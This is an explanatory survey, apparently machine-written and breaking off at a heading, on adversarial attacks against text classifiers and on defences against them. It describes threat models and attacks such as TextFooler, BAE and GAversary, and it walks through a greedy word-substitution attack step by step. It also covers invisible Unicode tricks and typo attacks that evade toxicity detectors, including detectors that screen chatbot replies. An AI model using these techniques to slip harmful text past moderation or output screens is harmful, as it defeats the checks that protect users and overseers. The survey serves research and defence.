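# Character, word and sentence attacks on text classifiers: which are realistic threats?

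## What does a threat model for a text classifier specify?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed list. Spam filters classify email, toxicity detectors classify social media comments, and chatbot screens classify the chatbot's replies before a user sees them. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and most compute a score for each label, such as 0.97 for spam and 0.03 for legitimate mail, before they return one label.

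Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Splitting words into parts lets a model handle many words that are missing from its vocabulary, and a string that still matches nothing becomes an "unknown" token. BERT, a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018, learned from large amounts of unlabelled text to represent each token based on the words around it, so "bank" is represented by different numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan". A developer turns BERT into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples ("fine-tuning"). According to *Evasion Attacks* (2026), BERT established this pattern for the field.

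Anyone who gains from a wrong label has a reason to look for a text that produces one. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces adversarial examples against the simple statistical classifiers in spam filters back to 2004, well before neural networks took over the task. Adversarial examples became famous through images. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2015 in which a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change to the pixels that no viewer would notice.

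A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, may query and may change, and who reads the altered text. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that without a threat model, a claim that a system is robust is either impossible to test or trivial to refute. A trivial refutation for text would be to replace a hateful comment that trips a detector with "It's okay", an example from Chai and colleagues. The new comment will pass, but it will no longer say anything the attacker wanted to say.

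### Why "imperceptible" has no exact meaning for text

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for the eye to notice. In text, even the smallest edit changes a whole character, so two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

Some changes to a text are invisible, or nearly so, to a person reading it on a screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters with no visible form and characters from different alphabets that look the same. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used both, along with control characters that delete or reorder displayed text. Adding hidden characters to the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" lowered one classifier's toxicity score from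 96.8% to 8.2% without changing the displayed sentence. Boucher and colleagues call a change imperceptible if it leaves the displayed text as it was, or if an average reader using common fonts would overlook it. This definition depends on a screen, a font and a reader, and a program that compares the underlying codes detects the change immediately.

For ordinary edits, there is no agreed line between perceptible and imperceptible changes. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) treats changes to words and sentences as perceptible and some scrambling of letters as possibly imperceptible, and reports that experts disagree about how much scrambling a reader notices. According to *VertAttack* (2024), many attack papers do not require imperceptibility, and requiring it would disqualify nearly all character-level attacks. A threat model therefore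 needs to list the permitted changes explicitly.

### Goal, knowledge and queries

The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). These goals are the same when there are only two labels, but they differ for a classifier that sorts news into world, sports, business and technology. The direction of the error also matters, because a spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail and gains little from the reverse. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) repeat a distinction from older work on spam between a spammer who must get one specific message through and one who is content to get any message through, and who therefore has far more freedom in what to write.

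Knowledge comes in four grades in the scheme of Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*:

- With full access to the model (white-box), the attacker can compute gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input pushes the score up or down, and can pick the most damaging edit directly.
- With access to scores only, the attacker makes an edit, sees the spam score drop from 0.97 to 0.91, keeps the edit and tries another.
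- With access to labels only, there is no such sign of progress until the label flips.
- With no access, the attacker edits blind.

The term "black-box" usually covers everything below full access, so it doesn't specify whether the attacker sees scores, which greatly affects how hard the search for a successful attack is. Access can also be mixed. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) concerns a classifier that a company has built on a publicly available model. The attacker can examine the internals of the public model but can only submit texts to the finished classifier.

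Researchers often grant the attacker more knowledge than a real one would have. Carlini and colleagues defend this practice by citing the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on its workings staying secret. A classifier that withstands an attacker with full access also withstands one with less, but a classifier that withstands the weaker attacker may still fail against the stronger one.

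Many published attacks require an unrealistic number of queries. Zang and colleagues cite a score-based attack that needed more than 2,000 queries on average to alter a single text. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* assumes that the operator limits queries or charges for them. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) argues that a website can easily spot and block hundreds or thousands of submissions that differ by a word. It describes a more plausible attacker, who works on a private copy of the classifier, or a close imitation, and submits only the final version. This attack depends on transfer, meaning that a text which fools the copy must also fool the original. Since websites rarely share the exact classifier they use for moderation, *VertAttack* includes tests in which the copy differs from the original.

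### Permitted changes and readers

Carlini and colleagues express the usual limit on changes as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is the largest distance allowed. For text, D might be the edit distance, the number of replaced words, or an estimate of the difference in meaning, and each choice admits different attacks. A limit of k replaced words, for example, rules out rewriting a whole sentence. *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (2020) therefore replaces the word limit with two others, one on grammar, measured by how improbable the sentence is under a language model, and one on the difference in meaning.

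Morris and colleagues sort the limits attackers may face into four kinds, and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the limit on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" violates the limit on grammar. Spelling summer as "5umm3r", along with a few similar changes, violates the limit on character overlap. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the grammar and meaning but violates the limit on suspicion, because Shakespeare never used "gonna" and a reader may suspect tampering.

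Whether an attacker needs to avoid suspicion depends on who reads the text and in what setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the reader need not be the attacker's opponent. Viewers of a pirated boxing match are on the pirate's side and put up with obvious cropping, and someone who comes across an abusive post may be a neutral third party. Some attackers therefore don't need to hide their edits. Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by how much freedom the attacker has. In the strictest setting, the attacker is given an input and must return one that nobody can tell from it. In looser settings, the attacker may change the input visibly as long as the content survives, or may write a new one that carries the required content or merely looks genuine. In the loosest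 setting, the attacker may submit any input at all.

### One review at three levels

Researchers usually classify the changes by the unit the attacker edits. The character-level and word-level versions of the film review below come from *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021); the sentence-level versions are invented to match. Each version illustrates a kind of edit and may not fool a given classifier.

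| Level | Review |
|---|---|
| Original | The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it! |
| Character | The movie was absolutely f4ntastic and I loved it! |
| Word | The film was absolutely fantastic and I loved it! |
| Sentence, by addition | The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it! The cinema opened in 1987. |
| Sentence, by rewriting | What a superb film, I enjoyed every minute of it. |

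A person easily reads "f4ntastic" as "fantastic", but this character-level edit can change the model's input considerably. "Fantastic" may be a single token, while "f4ntastic" may break into several fragments that carry little of the word's positive meaning. A word-level attack leaves every word correctly spelled and relies on the model having learned slightly different associations for words with similar meanings, such as "movie" and "film". Most of the research has been on word substitution, the main form of word-level attack.

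The boundaries between levels are less clear than the table suggests. Roth and colleagues add levels for parts of words ("fantastical" for "fantastic") and phrases ("the cinematic experience" for "the movie"). *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) classifies HotFlip, a white-box method that uses gradients to choose which characters to swap, as a character-level attack, while *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021) classifies it as a hybrid.

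Universal triggers are the hardest attacks to assign to a level. A universal trigger is one fixed sequence of words that an attacker adds to any input. Chai and colleagues count the insertion of words as a word-level attack and reserve the sentence level for rewriting, which would make a trigger a word-level attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), by contrast, defines sentence-level attacks as the insertion of new sentences, and the 2023 survey includes among them AddAny, a method that adds a string of words that need not form a sentence. On that reading a trigger is a sentence-level attack, and many researchers classify it that way. This groups a fixed phrase, identical for every input, with a fresh paraphrase of each message, although the two require quite different things of an attacker. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026)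 instead separates local edits to existing text from the injection of new text, which is the more informative division for triggers.

### Looking alike and meaning the same

TextAttack is an open-source library for running adversarial attacks on text. Its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* groups attacks by how the altered text should resemble the original. It should either look almost the same or have the same meaning, even if it looks different. Character-level attacks generally belong to the first group and word substitutions to the second. TextBugger, an attack that mixes typos with synonyms, belongs to both.

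Edit distance, the usual measure of visual similarity, is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Turning "fantastic" into "f4ntastic" takes one edit. Turning "movie" into "film" takes five, though the meaning barely changes, while turning "now" into "not" takes one and can reverse a sentence's meaning. Visual similarity and similarity of meaning therefore need separate measures.

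Meaning is harder to measure. Asking people about every candidate text would be slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, so attack programs use a sentence encoder, which converts each text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The program then computes the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the original and altered texts. A value near 1 means that the encoder places the two texts close together, and if the value exceeds a chosen threshold, the program treats the meaning as preserved.

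Attacks often use a similarity model in place of human judgment. Morris and colleagues report that, on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, one popular encoder's scores had a correlation of 0.782 with the human ratings, and a version of BERT trained for the purpose reached 0.865. Those are respectable figures for ordinary sentences, but an attack searches through many candidates for one that passes the similarity check. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) examines the risk that this search finds a text that fools the similarity model as well as the classifier.

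An adversarial example is valid if people would still give it the original label. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the label, but not always. Morris and colleagues construct an exception in which the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" then keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Stricter definitions require both the label and the meaning to stay the same.

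### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Two figures summarise most experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a change that causes an error. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no such change. TextAttack's documentation includes an example of DeepWordBug, a character-level attack that misspells the words that most influence the result. The target was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

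The test used 200 reviews. The model misclassified 43 of them before the attack, so the program skipped those. It classified the other 157 correctly, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of these and failed on 29. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and the accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%. A successful attack took 32.7 queries on average and changed 15.5% of the words, or about three words in a 19-word review.

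The two figures have different denominators, and a simple relation connects them:

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Here that gives 0.785 × 0.185, or about 14.5%. A model with an original accuracy of 95% and the same ASR would end at about 17.5%, so accuracy under attack depends partly on how accurate the classifier was originally, whereas the ASR isolates the effect of the attack.

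Neither figure includes a reader's judgement. The 128 successes are texts that changed the model's output within the limits programmed into the attack, and if those limits are loose, a person may also label some of the texts differently. The figures depend just as heavily on the rest of the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, says that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different ones. Chai and colleagues list two attacks on detectors of harmful content in which a large language model wrote the altered texts. One had an ASR of 90.7% against HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language, and the other had 15.7% against BERT on misinformation. Both are sentence-level attacks, but the classifiers, the data and the instructions to the language model all differed, so we can't tell from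 these rates which attack is stronger.

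## Why did word substitution become the standard attack to study?

Researchers often justify their focus on word substitution with an argument by elimination:

1. Spelling software can correct typos, so character-level attacks are easy to stop.
2. Sentence-level changes are conspicuous or hard to control, and universal triggers seldom succeed.
3. Word substitutions read naturally and often fool the classifier.
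4. Word substitution is therefore the threat to study.

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), who propose a word-level attack called the Reversible Jump Attack, write that character-level attacks are "easily countered due to noticeable misspellings" and that sentence-level attacks often produce "complex, hard-to-read text". They therefore focus on word-level attacks, which they say are gaining preference for their "effectiveness and subtlety". The 2021 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* similarly describes character-level attacks as "easy to defend against" with a spell check, notes that paraphrases take longer to generate, and rates word-level changes as less perceptible to people and harder to defend against.

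Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) make a fuller case in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, where they justify the need for their proposed defence against synonym substitution. They argue that automatic checks catch edits that break spelling or grammar, while paraphrases often fail to keep the original meaning. A synonym is a real word that fits the grammar and keeps the meaning, so software and human reviewers both have more trouble detecting it.

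### How well the premises hold up

Many papers repeat the premise about typos. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) claims that a simple spell checker is enough to defend a neural network, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* says that spell checkers easily detect character-level attacks. The experimental results are more mixed. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) reports that a model that recognises misspelled words provides a strong defence. However, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) had found that an autocorrector recovered far less accuracy when the attack deleted two characters per chosen word instead of one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) found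 that word recognition works only against attackers who follow certain restrictions, such as not changing the first and last letters of each word.

Ni and colleagues' phrase about noticeable misspellings also combines the claim that a person will notice a misspelling with the claim that a program can repair it. Either may be true without the other, and only the program's repair protects a classifier that works without human review.

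The claim that universal triggers seldom succeed is harder to attribute. The objections to sentence-level attacks quoted above concern readability, meaning and speed, not low success. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, say the opposite, that triggers change the classifier's prediction for most sentences. Xu does complain of inefficiency in a 2023 MIT thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, but about attacks that search for combinations of several words and need many queries to find one. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack* counts triggers as word-level attacks, so under that classification an objection to sentence-level attacks wouldn't apply to them.

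The claim that word substitutions read naturally rests largely on automatic similarity scores. In a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, human raters judged that only 69% of the film reviews altered by TextFooler, a popular word-level attack, kept their original label. Ni and colleagues write that researchers broadly regard the word as the optimal unit of attack, but they cite a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang that their introduction uses as its example of a sentence-level attack.

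Even if all the premises were true, the comparison would be uneven, because the classifier is assumed to have a spelling corrector against typos but no defence against synonyms. Wang and colleagues themselves report an effective defence against synonyms, an encoder that gives every word in a cluster of synonyms the same code before the text reaches the classifier.

### How a word-level attack works

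Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) observe in *R&R* that attacks based on synonyms and those based on language models follow a similar procedure. The attacker lists possible changes, applies the one that misleads the classifier most, and repeats until the label changes. A typical attack has four steps, illustrated here with the review "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!" and invented scores.

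The attacker begins by ranking the words by influence. A common measure is the drop in the correct label's score when a word is missing:

influence of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f(x) is the score the classifier gives the correct label of text x. Suppose the full review scores 0.97 for "positive". Without "fantastic" it scores 0.80, without "loved" 0.88, and without "movie" 0.96. The influences are 0.17, 0.09 and 0.01, so the attacker starts with "fantastic". Ranking the words takes one query for each of the nine words plus one for the original review, ten in total.

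Next, the attacker lists candidates to replace "fantastic", perhaps "terrific", "fabulous", "fantasy" and "imaginary", and filters out the unsuitable ones. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on, rejects "fantasy" because it is a noun. A sentence encoder compares the whole altered review with the original and rejects "imaginary" if the similarity falls below a threshold.

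Finally, the attacker submits the review with each remaining candidate. If "terrific" lowers the score to 0.75 and "fabulous" lowers it to 0.62, the attacker keeps "fabulous". The label is still "positive", so the attacker moves on to "loved". Replacing it with "adored" lowers the score to 0.46, which changes the label. The finished text is "The movie was absolutely fabulous and I adored it!", which readers would still call positive.

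This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best available change at each step and never revisits earlier changes. It also needs scores, because labels alone would not show which words matter most. *R&R* therefore assumes the attacker can see the classifier's probability for every label and has some unlabelled text of the same kind, but does not know the model's architecture or gradients.

Xu and colleagues identify two weaknesses of the greedy approach. It tends to change the words that matter most to the sentence's meaning, since those often have the most influence on the label. It also misses changes that have no effect alone but fool the classifier in combination. Their own attack rewrites short spans at random, sometimes accepts a version that scores worse, and periodically reverses unnecessary edits.

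Ni and colleagues show how word substitution can go wrong, using the sentence "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". The PWWS attack changes three words to produce "I do really like this photo because I dislike thrillers". This turns "do not like" into "do really like", yet the classifier still returns the correct label, "negative". An attack based on a genetic algorithm fools the classifier by replacing "thrillers" with "science", but this changes the reason for disliking the film. The Reversible Jump Attack succeeds by changing only "because" to "as".

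### Where the substitutes come from

Four attacks appear again and again in this research: PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE. They differ mainly in how they find candidates.

PWWS, from 2019, takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each word in the text, it finds the synonym that most lowers the correct label's score. Wang and colleagues explain that it then orders the words for replacement by combining the size of that drop with the word's influence. A very influential word can move down the order if none of its synonyms lowers the score much. PWWS relies on WordNet to preserve the meaning, which is a weak safeguard for words with several senses because a synonym for one sense may be wrong for another.

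*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses embeddings of single words. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which can make "good" and "bad" neighbours. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. It then filters the candidates with a part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder, as described above. According to Xu and colleagues in *R&R*, replacing words with synonyms without regard to context still produces unnatural sentences.

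BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, try to solve this problem by using BERT to generate candidates. BERT learned partly by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so it can suggest words that fit a given position. BERT-Attack ranks the input's words by how sensitive the classifier is to them and tries replacing the highest-ranked ones first. BAE can insert new words as well as replace existing ones.

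A word that fits the sentence may still have the wrong meaning, as Ni and colleagues point out. In "The movie was absolutely ___", BERT could reasonably suggest "terrible" as well as "fantastic". In a test in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), BAE changed a film review's praise for "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" to "a short, naturally dramatic piece". It also changed "portray themselves" to the ungrammatical "appear themselves" in the same review. An attack that uses BERT to generate candidate words therefore depends heavily on its similarity check.

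### How often the attacks succeed

An early study, *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reports that TextFooler reduced one classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews to 0% by changing only 3.5% of the words. The classifier was WordCNN, a convolutional network with an older design than BERT. BERT kept more of its accuracy on every dataset in the study, and TextFooler had to change a larger share of the words to fool it.

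Later tests show how much an attack's success depends on the similarity limit. The table gives attack success rates against BERT on AG News (news items in four categories) and MR (short film reviews). The figures for the looser limit come from Xu and colleagues in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, and those for the stricter limit from Xu and colleagues in *R&R*. CLARE is a later attack that uses a model related to BERT to replace, insert or merge words.

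| Attack | News, similarity above 0.8 | News, similarity above 0.95 | Film reviews, similarity above 0.8 | Film reviews, similarity above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 16.8% | 72.4% | 26.0% |
| BAE | 19.3% | not tested | 41.3% | not tested |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 28.8% | 90.0% | 48.4% |

The two papers trained their BERT classifiers separately, so other differences may account for part of the gap, but the classifiers' accuracies before the attack were within one percentage point of each other on both datasets. TextFooler's 65% success rate on news was measured under one particular limit on the attack, and under a stricter limit the rate falls to about a quarter of that.

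The attacks also differ in speed. In the *R&R* experiments, TextFooler took an average of 0.45 seconds per film review and CLARE took 14.4 seconds. TextFooler is therefore convenient for testing a defence on thousands of texts, even though CLARE succeeds more often.

### A finite number of texts

Word substitution also has a technical attraction for researchers. If each word has a fixed list of permitted substitutes, the attacker can produce only a finite number of texts, and researchers can calculate that number. Wang and colleagues define the list for a word w as its k nearest neighbours among the embeddings, excluding any farther away than a distance δ. They used k = 10 and δ = 0.5 in their experiments.

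The number of possible texts is the product of the number of options at each position. Consider a text with 10 replaceable words, each with four substitutes. Counting the original word, there are five options at each position:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 texts

With 10 substitutes per word, there would be 11¹⁰ texts, or about 26 billion.

A greedy attack needs only a tiny fraction of these. In the smaller example, it uses at most 51 queries: one for the original text, 10 to rank the words and up to 40 to try every substitute once. It may miss a successful combination, but it needs few enough queries to run on a whole dataset.

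A defender can use the same list to prove that no attack within it will succeed. Submitting all 9,765,625 texts would be slow, so researchers use interval bound propagation, which replaces the numbers that represent each word with ranges wide enough to cover all the permitted substitutes, then calculates the highest and lowest scores that each label could receive. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, none of the texts can change the result. Wang and colleagues note that the method requires too much computation for large models such as BERT and lowers accuracy on ordinary text.

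A finite vocabulary also lets researchers measure a weakness exactly. Xu and colleagues took every word in BERT's vocabulary and tried it at every position in each sentence that the classifier had labelled correctly. They define the flip capability of a word w, written κ(w), as the share of those sentences in which putting w in place of some other word changes the label. The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is then

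ρ = 1 − average κ over the vocabulary

The calculation took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for the film reviews. ρ was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for reviews, so an average word could flip about 9% of the news items and 16% of the reviews. Some words could flip far more, such as "Linux", which could flip 49% of the news items. The researchers consider it implausible that this one word would turn a sports or business story into a technology story, and think it more likely that the classifier learned a superficial association. These figures include flips caused by substitutions that make the sentence absurd, so they are an upper limit on what a careful attacker could do with one word.

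Typos can be listed too, but the lists are much longer. The nine-letter word "fantastic" allows 9 deletions, 8 swaps of neighbouring letters, 225 replacements and 260 insertions, or 502 possible edits using lowercase letters alone. Nobody can write out a complete list of paraphrases for a sentence.

Wang and colleagues say that for text they can easily find "almost all synonymous neighbors" of an input, but they exclude rephrased sentences. They count only texts that differ from the original word by word, while a real attacker can write others. Ease of analysis is a good reason for researchers to study word substitution, but it is not evidence that spammers prefer it.

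### The same threat model in 2026

Researchers still study word substitution under largely the same assumptions. In June 2026, Singh and colleagues published GAversary, an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a group of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and makes random changes to the results.

Each candidate in GAversary is a list of replacements. For "green grapes are very tasty", one candidate replaces "grapes" with "apples" and "very" with "highly". The program favours candidates that bring the classifier close to an error. It combines two of them by keeping each replacement with a probability of 50%, then adds a new replacement for a random word. It chooses the replacement that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label, from words whose embeddings fit the surrounding context of up to four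 words on each side. The search ends when the label changes or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

Unlike TextFooler, GAversary doesn't filter by part of speech or similarity. Singh and colleagues measured similarity with a sentence encoder only to describe the results. They compared the attack with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack designed for fast adversarial training. These are the results against BERT, with the average number of queries in the last column:

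| Texts | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 84.2% before attack | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
| | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 0.87 | 18 |
| | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |
| News, 95.1% before attack | BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 0.93 | 123 |
| | A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 0.91 | 27 |
| | GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 0.88 | 218 |

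On film reviews, GAversary had an attack success rate of about 77%, calculated from the classifier's accuracy under attack, compared with 57% for BAE. It changed about four words in a 20-word review, while BAE changed fewer than three. On news, GAversary's success rate was about 23%. The older WordCNN network was much easier to fool, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 76.8% to 5.8%.

The similarity scores are only slightly lower than those of the other attacks, but several of the altered texts read badly. In one review, tears that "cascade over the screen" became crying that cascades "over per screen". Singh and colleagues saw "the" replaced with "per" several times, by both GAversary and A2T. They recommend GAversary for security tests in fields such as finance, law and medicine, where finding as many weaknesses as possible may be worth some unrealistic changes. That is reasonable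 for a stress test, but such changes lose the natural wording that was supposed to make word substitution the realistic threat.

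## Can a spelling corrector undo character-level attacks?

Spelling software can correct typos well if the attacker follows certain rules about where to place them, but an attacker who ignores those rules defeats even purpose-built correctors almost every time.

### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Danish Pruthi, Bhuwan Dhingra and Zachary Lipton argue for correction in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They first measured the damage typos can do, using an attack that can swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attack never changes the first or last letter of a word, because psychologists have found that people can still read a word with a scrambled middle if its ends are intact. It also skips words of fewer than four letters and very common words such as "the". With one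 edit allowed, it tries every permitted edit until the label changes. With two, it keeps the most damaging first edit and then tries every permitted edit on the other words.

The attacks targeted a BERT model trained to label film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. One edit cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits cut it to 24.6%, well below random guessing. The accuracy of an older network that looks up whole words in a fixed vocabulary fell less under one edit, from 79.2% to 58.6%. That network treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown token, so the attacker can remove the word but do little else. BERT splits different misspellings into different fragments, so the attacker can choose the misspelling that does the most harm.

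Pruthi and colleagues then placed a second network, a word recogniser, in front of the classifier. For each word in the misspelled sentence, it predicts the correctly spelled word, taking the surrounding words into account. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and the counts of the letters in between, ignoring their order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, and swapping inner letters does almost no harm. They trained the recogniser to reconstruct film reviews after adding typos to them. This needs no sentiment labels, and one recogniser can protect several classifiers.

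The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and needs a fallback for all other words. Pruthi and colleagues compared three fallbacks: passing the word on unchanged, sending it to a larger recogniser with about 78,000 words, and replacing it with a neutral word such as "a". The table compares these with After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker. The last three columns give BERT's accuracy.

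| Defence | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, word unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, larger vocabulary | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

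The neutral word gives the best protection. It recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack, at a cost of two percentage points on ordinary reviews. Yet it gets more words wrong than the larger vocabulary does. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which measures how many different results an attacker can produce by misspelling a word:

sensitivity = average of (distinct inputs reaching the classifier ÷ misspellings tried)

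Suppose an attacker tries 100 misspellings of "fantastic". One corrector restores the word 90 times and produces a different wrong word each of the other ten times, giving 11 distinct results and a sensitivity of 11%. Another restores the word only 85 times but outputs "a" the other 15 times, giving two distinct results and a sensitivity of 2%. The second corrector makes more mistakes, but the first gives the attacker ten wrong words to choose from, and one of them may fool the classifier.

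An ordinary spell checker can make a classifier more vulnerable to attack. With After the Deadline correcting its input, the older whole-word network scored 55.8% under a one-edit attack, slightly below its 58.6% with no protection. This may be because replacing an unknown token with a real but wrong word can do more harm than leaving it unknown.

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word can lower accuracy when rare words matter. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, because it replaced some correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words as they were did not lower accuracy on unaltered text, and it kept accuracy at 81.5% under two edits, compared with 31% for BERT alone.

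Pruthi and colleagues also checked whether people could still understand the attacked reviews. They gave human readers 50 reviews that typos had caused BERT to misclassify and 50 unaltered ones. Readers identified the correct sentiment in 48 of the attacked reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. A few typos of this kind therefore rarely change what a review says to a reader. This makes the attack more useful, but it also suggests that enough of the original text remains for a defence to recover the meaning.

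### One code for many spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) considers a stronger attack than two typos per sentence, allowing one typo in every word. Under a simple greedy attack of this kind, BERT with Pruthi's recogniser averaged only 35.3% accuracy over six classification tasks.

Their own defence gives the same code to words that are easily confused through typos, without recovering the original word. The classifier is then trained on the codes instead of the words. Wang and colleagues' synonym encoder works the same way, but groups words by meaning.

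The difficulty is that a typo may have several possible sources. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". If those two words have different codes, one of them must change its code when the attacker writes "aut". If they share a code, the typo is harmless, but the classifier can no longer tell the words apart. Jones and colleagues call resistance to typos "stability" and the ability to tell words apart "fidelity". They measure stability as

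stability = −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that its permitted spellings can produce. The score is highest when all the spellings of every word lead to a single code.

Maximising stability alone puts long chains of words into one group. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but each shares one with "abet", so all three would receive the same code. That is a high price for protecting a word as rare as "abet". Jones and colleagues therefore add a fidelity score, which falls when frequent words share a code, and set the balance with a number γ between 0 and 1:

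combined score = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most frequent of them. A string that is not a permitted typo of any known word gets an "unknown" code.

The main advantage of this method is that its accuracy under attack can be proved. Each word can produce only a few codes, so a program can often run the classifier on every sequence of codes that an attacker could cause. This gives the exact accuracy against all permitted typos, not just those that a particular search finds. BERT with these encodings averaged 71.3% by this measure. The true gap between this figure and the recogniser's 35.3% may be larger, because a more thorough attack could lower the recogniser's accuracy further.

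### An ordinary spell checker against commercial services

A purpose-built defence is not always necessary. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tested a context-aware spell checker from Microsoft on attacks against five toxicity detectors, including Google's Perspective. For each influential word, their TextBugger attack tries five changes:

- inserting a space
- deleting an inner letter
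- swapping two neighbouring inner letters
- replacing a letter with a look-alike or a keyboard neighbour
- replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning

It keeps whichever change lowers the toxicity score most. DeepWordBug, the other attack in the test, uses only character edits. The table gives the attack success rates before and after spell checking.

| Detector | TextBugger before | TextBugger after | DeepWordBug before | DeepWordBug after |
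|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| IBM classifier | 61.8% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| Facebook fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 13.9% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% | 79.3% | 35.1% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% | 53.1% | 30.4% |

The spell checker helped against both TextBugger and DeepWordBug on every detector. On IMDB film reviews, it cut TextBugger's success rate against Amazon's sentiment service from 100% to 20.8%. Some of the remaining successes came from whole-word replacements rather than typos, and the checker corrected fewer than 10% of those replacements. DeepWordBug is therefore the better test of spelling correction, and the checker cut its success rate by about half.

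The test also favors the checker, because the edits were selected to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the checker can run each candidate typo through it first and discard any that it corrects.

### Charmer and the five limits

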